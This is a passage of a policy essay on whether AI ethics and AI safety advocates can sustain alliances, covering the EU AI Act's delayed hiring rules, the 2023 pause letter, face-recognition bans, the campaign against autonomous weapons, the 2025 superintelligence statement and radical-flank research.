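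In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament presented the changes as simplification that kept the law's main provisions. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, criticised the changes for the opposite reason to the campaigners. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time.

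For some job applicants, though, the effect of the delay may be permanent. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 and do not apply to a system first sold before then unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a vendor that lawfully sells a single copy before that date can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay added sixteen months in which a new tool could qualify. A vendor that launches a tool in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2032, and would have a reason not to improve it. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but there is no such deadline for tools sold to private employers.

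The regulation also does not make clear when a tool built on a frontier model would lose the exemption. If the model's developer replaces it with a newer one, the tool's rankings may change even though the vendor's own code stays the same. A regulator could well call that a significant change in design.

The ethics camp won on some points. The Commission had proposed ending the registration duty for vendors who claim an exemption from the high-risk category, but the legislators kept it in a simpler form. They made it easier for equality bodies to obtain a company's documents through the market surveillance authority. They also added fines for suppliers, including model developers, that fail in their duty to help the makers of high-risk systems comply. The fines should help the companies Berrick described, which struggled to get information from model developers. The legislators also added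 a ban on apps that make fake intimate images of real people.

The safety camp suffered a minor loss when the Omnibus removed the Commission's power under the original Act to formally approve a code of practice and make it valid throughout the EU. But the rules on systemic risk kept their timetable, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

### Who opposed the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause of the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused. The pause threatened the interests of both camps, so neither would have given anything up by joining the other to oppose it. The proposal four months later postponed only the rules that matter most to the ethics camp.

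Digital-rights groups led the opposition to the proposal. Days before it appeared, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, called on the Commission not to reopen the AI Act and the EU's data-protection laws. In January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities supported simplification in principle but expressed concern about the delay and opposed the plan to end registration for exempt systems.

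It is unclear how many safety organisations opposed the postponement, or whether any campaigned against it jointly with the digital-rights groups. The Future of Life Institute publishes the full text of the Act and the Omnibus online, including the parts on hiring, which is useful but is not campaigning. Safety groups had about seven months, from November to June, to oppose the delay for CV tools. Political effort on this issue would have been strong evidence of an alliance, because the protections safety groups wanted for themselves were already secure and they would have been defending those of their partners.

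### One law with separate chapters

The Act mostly addresses the two camps' concerns separately. A CV vendor deals with a national authority, harmonised standards and self-assessment, while a frontier developer deals with the Commission, a voluntary code and outside evaluators. An advocate can work on one chapter for years without reading the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's notion of compartmentalised coexistence describes this arrangement well.

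Sharing a law still has some value, because a proposal to repeal the whole Act would threaten both camps and give them a reason to fight it together. But legislators can usually weaken a law by amending one chapter at a time, as they did in 2026, and then only the people who care about that chapter have an urgent reason to object.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may become a stronger link between AI ethics and AI safety. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. If OpenAI sold a CV-screening tool based on one of its models, the office would oversee both how the tool treats women and whether the model could help someone make a weapon. It could order access to the tool, appoint independent auditors and impose fines. If an independent vendor built the same tool on the same model, a national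 authority would supervise the tool, while the AI Office would supervise only the model.

The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget negotiations. Both camps need the office to have enough inspectors, so they could campaign together for its budget. They would still have to agree on how those inspectors should divide their time.

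## How long alliances for bans have lasted

Alliances for bans have a longer record than one might expect, given the claim that alliances for audits outlast them. The campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013, before any law on AI audits existed. Most other campaigns for bans or pauses are much younger, and one of the best known never brought the AI ethics and AI safety camps together.

### The letter asking for a pause

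The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories did not pause.

Its first reference was to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper criticised large language models for their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from web text, and fluent output that people mistake for understanding. All four writers had good reason to want AI companies restrained. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team, and both lost their jobs in the dispute over the paper.

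All four rejected the letter. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In a joint reply at the end of the month, the four agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI output, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They wanted attention on worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They asked for rules requiring companies to document their models and disclose their training data.

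No partnership formed, so the four tests of durability cannot be applied. Abolitionism may not be the only reason, since the letter also asked for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem", liability for harm, new regulators, and safety protocols checked by independent experts. These requests make up much of the list of shared measures that Arnold and Toner drew up a year later. Agreeing on many instruments did not bring the two sides together.

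The two camps disagreed about the reasons for a pause, and the letter gave those reasons in its opening paragraphs. Sunstein would have advised leaving them out. The scope of the pause deepened the disagreement. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute tried to reassure readers that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, but those were the systems the ethics camp thought were hurting people.

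The institute did find a partner in October 2023, when it published a joint letter on licensing AI with Encode Justice, a youth group that had started out campaigning against algorithmic injustice. The letter addressed both present harms and future threats. The two organisations were still signing documents together in 2026, but by then the youth group, now called Encode, had shifted its focus so far towards catastrophic risk that it counts as a safety organisation.

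### Face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using face recognition. More than a dozen cities followed, including Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon. Portland also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. The American Civil Liberties Union and local civil-rights groups led many of these campaigns. They relied heavily on evidence from the ethics camp, such as Gender Shades, while the safety camp played no visible part.

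Some of the bans were short-lived. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, then let its police use it again in 2022 to investigate violent crime. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval. A law passed a year later lifted that restriction, but required the software to score at least 98 per cent in NIST's accuracy tests, with minimal differences between demographic groups. Virginia had replaced a ban with a technical standard, as abolitionists expect when the case for a ban depends on error rates.

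Other bans stayed in force but did not entirely stop the practice. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking police elsewhere to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had been getting live alerts from a privately run camera network, though even the city's relaxed rules did not allow this.

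The organisations behind the bans have lasted better than the protection the bans provided. Members of Congress introduced a federal moratorium bill in 2020, 2021 and 2023. It never passed, but the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners kept backing it.

The Reclaim Your Face coalition, coordinated by European Digital Rights, launched in late 2020 to seek an EU ban on mass surveillance by face, gait or other bodily features. Its official citizens' petition fell far short of the million signatures required. The European Parliament nevertheless voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live face recognition in public places. The member states wanted exceptions for their police, and the Parliament gave way that December.

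The exceptions in Article 5 of the AI Act cover three purposes. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. They may also look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing such uses, and police need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

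Article 5 does not ban searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk. A police force that films a demonstration on Saturday and identifies the faces on Monday therefore follows the looser high-risk rules, which do not start until December 2027.

The coalition's members kept working together after this partial defeat. In 2025 European Digital Rights and other groups pressed the Commission to act against a Hungarian law that lets police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Pride marches. The same network then helped lead the opposition to the Digital Omnibus. By the standards set out at the start, this alliance has done rather well. It has acted together repeatedly, survived a loss and got part of what it wanted into law. But it is an alliance of digital-rights groups with the ethics camp, so it is weak evidence about whether ethics and safety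 groups can stay together.

### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the strongest evidence that alliances for bans can last. Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched it in April 2013 against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It now has more than 250 member organisations, most of them disarmament, human-rights, peace or religious groups that belong to neither the AI ethics nor the AI safety camp.

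Both camps have nevertheless taken part. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Two years later Stuart Russell and the institute made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny armed drones, and showed it at a campaign event during the UN talks in Geneva. On the ethics side, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the campaign. The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* also covers concerns an ethics researcher would recognise, with sections on racial bias, gender, tech workers and "digital dehumanisation", meaning the reduction of people to data that a machine acts on.

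The campaign has survived many defeats. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The parties to the treaty decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule. When the treaty's review conference failed to start negotiations in 2021, the campaign turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

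The Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (CADE Project, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). In October of that year, the UN Secretary-General had asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The committee has voted every year since. Votes in favour fell to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, when 5 states voted against (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), then rose to 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

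These votes measure governments' views and only indirectly how well the campaigners cooperate. They also overstate support for a treaty, because a government can vote for more talks without committing to binding rules. Before the review conference of November 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported the campaign's count of 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. At the conference, the campaign counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Part of the gap may exist because only 128 countries belong to the convention.

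The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead work on an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's president told AFP that delegates settled on "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

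The allies reacted in much the same way. The campaign called the mandate "watered-down", and the deputy arms director at Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to the Associated Press that governments were content to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". It is too early to know whether the allies will still be working together in a year, but they stayed together after the failure of 2021.

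A change of government in Washington has made their task harder without obviously dividing them. The United States neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained, and it did neither when the full Assembly voted in December 2024, judging by the list from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. By November 2025 it was voting with Russia against two other resolutions on military AI, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. However, the United States has been reluctant to accept a binding treaty since long before the present administration.

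Nobody seems to have offered the campaign a settlement that would satisfy only one camp yet, but one may emerge in the next two years. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The first ban most directly addresses the ethics camp's fear of machines that sort people by their data, while the second is close to the safety camp's main concern. A government that wanted to split the campaign could accept one ban and refuse the other.

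The campaign has also produced very little that would last if it ended. After thirteen years it has a series of resolutions, a regular place on the General Assembly's agenda and a group of experts with a two-year mandate, but no treaty. It is the clearest case of an alliance that has lasted without yet winning the protection it wants.

Reformists can fairly point out that the treaty under discussion would regulate some weapons as well as ban others. The conference's president expects the experts to work out which weapons international law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. Someone would have to test the permitted weapons, which would raise many of the problems of auditing. But the campaign's members joined to stop machines from deciding whom to kill, not to promote audits, and that aim has held them together for longer than the AI ethics and AI safety camps have been quarrelling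 in public.

### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that such a system could be built safely and controllably. In 2026 the institute's website showed more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter had.

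Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mix of signatories: the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a former president of Ireland and Prince Harry. The text they signed gives its reasons only in a short preamble, which mentions unemployment, civil liberties, national security and extinction together. This makes it close to an incompletely theorised agreement, and the institute had perhaps learned from its experience in 2023.

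Its signatories disagree about whether it is a ban. One of them, writing for Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell, who also signed, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text allows both readings because it does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how strong public support would have to be. A reformist can therefore treat the conditions as a very demanding safety test, while an abolitionist can expect them never to be met.

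Few of the prominent names came from the ethics camp. Hardin's announcement named Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, but nobody who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

The statement led to further joint action. In March 2026 the institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the prohibition and adds 32 other principles on subjects such as monopolies, children's use of chatbots, privacy and companies' liability. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive organisations took part. At least eleven people whom Hardin had named as prominent signatories of the statement also endorsed the declaration, including Bannon, Rice, Bengio and Russell.

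More of the ethics camp joined this time. TechEquity endorsed the declaration, as did Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Other endorsers include Fathom, as well as PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign to stop the development of superintelligence. A year earlier, TechEquity's campaigning arm had opposed Fathom over legal immunity for audited products in a California auditing bill, but both organisations endorsed this declaration, which lists a prohibition first.

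The terms still favoured one side, as none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, policing or biased decisions, the ethics camp's oldest subjects. Neither the AI Now Institute nor the Algorithmic Justice League endorsed the principles.

Besides a prohibition, the declaration calls for independent oversight, independent safety standards and tests of chatbots before release, so it is difficult to credit the alliance to prohibition alone. At least five of the groups that endorsed it in March (the Future of Life Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies) were also among the twenty organisations that asked the Senate for mandatory audits in September. These groups, at least, belong to a single alliance that asks for different things on different occasions, so they can't be used to compare how long alliances for bans and for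 audits last.

The statement was little more than a year old in December 2026, and it has produced no law or public body. Nobody has yet offered its supporters a compromise, such as strict rules for children's chatbots in return for dropping their demand for a prohibition. Many of the faith groups, parents' groups and unions might find that attractive.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres usually begins with residents who worry about electricity bills, water, noise or farmland. It grew into a national campaign in December 2025, when more than 230 environmental and community organisations, led by Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres. In the 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The publication Transformer concluded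 that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Both AI camps have reasons to join residents who oppose data centres. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper discussed the environmental cost of training language models, and someone who wants to halt that training could welcome anything that limits computing power. But the residents can get what they want without helping either camp. If nine counties refuse a data centre and a tenth accepts it, residents in the nine counties have won, but the company can still train its model. A company can also agree to pay for its own power lines and recycle its water, which would answer many residents' complaints without changing the model's safety or its effects on job applicants.

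These campaigns may therefore be effective but still a poor basis for a lasting alliance between the camps. There is little sign of one so far. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, but the declaration has no principle on data centres, energy or water.

### Slowing down without stopping

Two appeals in 2026 were about the pace of AI development, though they sounded like calls for a halt. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the slowdown described earlier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

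Pacing delays stronger models but doesn't prevent them from being built, as abolition would. Suppose a company would normally produce a much stronger model every six months, and a rule makes it wait 90 days before using each one to help build the next. Each step then takes nine months, so the company reaches the same model after four steps, but in three years instead of two. An abolitionist who thinks that model would kill everyone has gained a year. A reformist may greatly value the extra three months that auditors have to work at each step.

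These appeals came from people who also build the technology, not from an alliance of the two camps. The employees' concern with automated research is a safety concern, and the ethics camp had no obvious role in either appeal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan Amodei published in November as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Judging by its arguments about industry-run oversight, AI Now would probably have similar suspicions, for very different reasons. Neither appeal is old enough to have faced a serious test, so neither should count as evidence for or against the durability of bans.

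### Why the campaigns are hard to compare

Ranking alliances by age alone would tend to put the unsuccessful ones highest, because a campaign that gets its ban has less reason to exist. The local groups that won San Francisco's ordinance in 2019 could have stopped meeting the following week, and by that measure they would have failed. A campaign that never wins, such as the one against autonomous weapons, can go on for decades.

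One way around this is to consider only alliances whose demands have not yet been met. Another is to look at what alliances do after they win. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a partial model for the campaign against autonomous weapons, won its treaty in 1997 and then monitored governments' compliance for decades. When five European countries moved to leave the treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia, the campaign was still active and opposed them. So a ban can provide the recurring work that supporters of audits say only their institutions provide, as long as someone monitors compliance.

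Signing a statement also takes much less time and money than serving on a standards committee. Anyone can sign the statement on superintelligence in less than a minute, and 5,000 of its signatures came from a separate petition by the campaign group Ekō. Sending staff to committee meetings in Brussels or Geneva means paying their salaries for years. If a study compared people who signed a call for a ban with members of a standards committee, the committee would look more durable, but that might only be because more committed people join committees.

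It is fairer to compare activities that take about the same effort. Among letters, twenty organisations backed the September request for audits and hundreds backed the Pro-Human declaration, though many of these were tiny. Among campaigns that require years of expert work, the one against autonomous weapons has kept both camps loosely involved since 2015. The audit side has no campaign as old. Its best example is the group of universities, companies and security specialists that has worked on protection for outside testers since 2024, in which the two camps were minor partners.

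This does not prove that bans hold people together better. Campaigns to ban weapons have unusual advantages, including a century of treaties to imitate and a large disarmament movement with its own money and staff. An alliance to ban both police face recognition and superintelligence would have none of these advantages.

### How demands for a ban affect reformists

Campaigns for bans and campaigns for audits can also affect each other. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals change the prospects of its moderates. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates seem reasonable by contrast or frighten opponents into making a deal with the moderates, and negative if the public or politicians start to see everyone in the movement as an extremist.

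The sociologist Herbert Haines popularised the idea in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He found that outside donors gave much more to moderate civil-rights organisations in the 1960s as radical ones became more prominent. This is consistent with a positive effect, although donors may also have had other reasons to give.

Experiments can separate the causes better. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described fictional animal-rights and climate groups to 2,772 people in the United States. People who read about a radical group as well as a moderate one were more supportive of the moderate one. Radical tactics, such as damaging property, had this effect, but radical aims did not. A later British survey by Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) fits this finding.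 After activists from Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, people who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth.

These findings are rather discouraging for anyone who hopes that calls to ban superintelligence will make audits more popular. Most people making such calls have radical aims but pursue them politely, mainly through open letters and lawful demonstrations. A few activists have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, but on too small a scale for most of the public to notice. However, the studies measured donations and public opinion, and AI companies and legislators may respond to a threatened ban quite differently from the public.

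In March 2020, ten months after San Francisco's ban on face recognition, Washington State passed a law that allowed government agencies to use the technology under certain conditions. Vendors had to let independent testers check their software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. Microsoft supported the law, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it because it wanted a moratorium. The threat of bans elsewhere may well have made compulsory testing look attractive to Microsoft. A reformist could call this a positive flank effect, while an abolitionist could say that the audit requirement helped to prevent a ban.

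Evidence of a negative effect in AI is mostly anecdotal. The venture capitalist's manifesto that Arnold and Toner quoted attacked both camps, which suggests that at least some opponents do not distinguish moderates from radicals. In 2023 the radical and moderate demands were in the same letter, so its request for audits could hardly benefit from the contrast between them, and few people remember that request.

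The public also may not see a conditional ban on superintelligence as radical. In a national poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 73 per cent of Americans wanted robust regulation of AI, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute had an interest in the result, and such questions are easy to agree with. But if the figures are roughly right, a conditional ban is almost as popular as regulation, and the reformists have little to gain from looking more moderate than those who want a ban.
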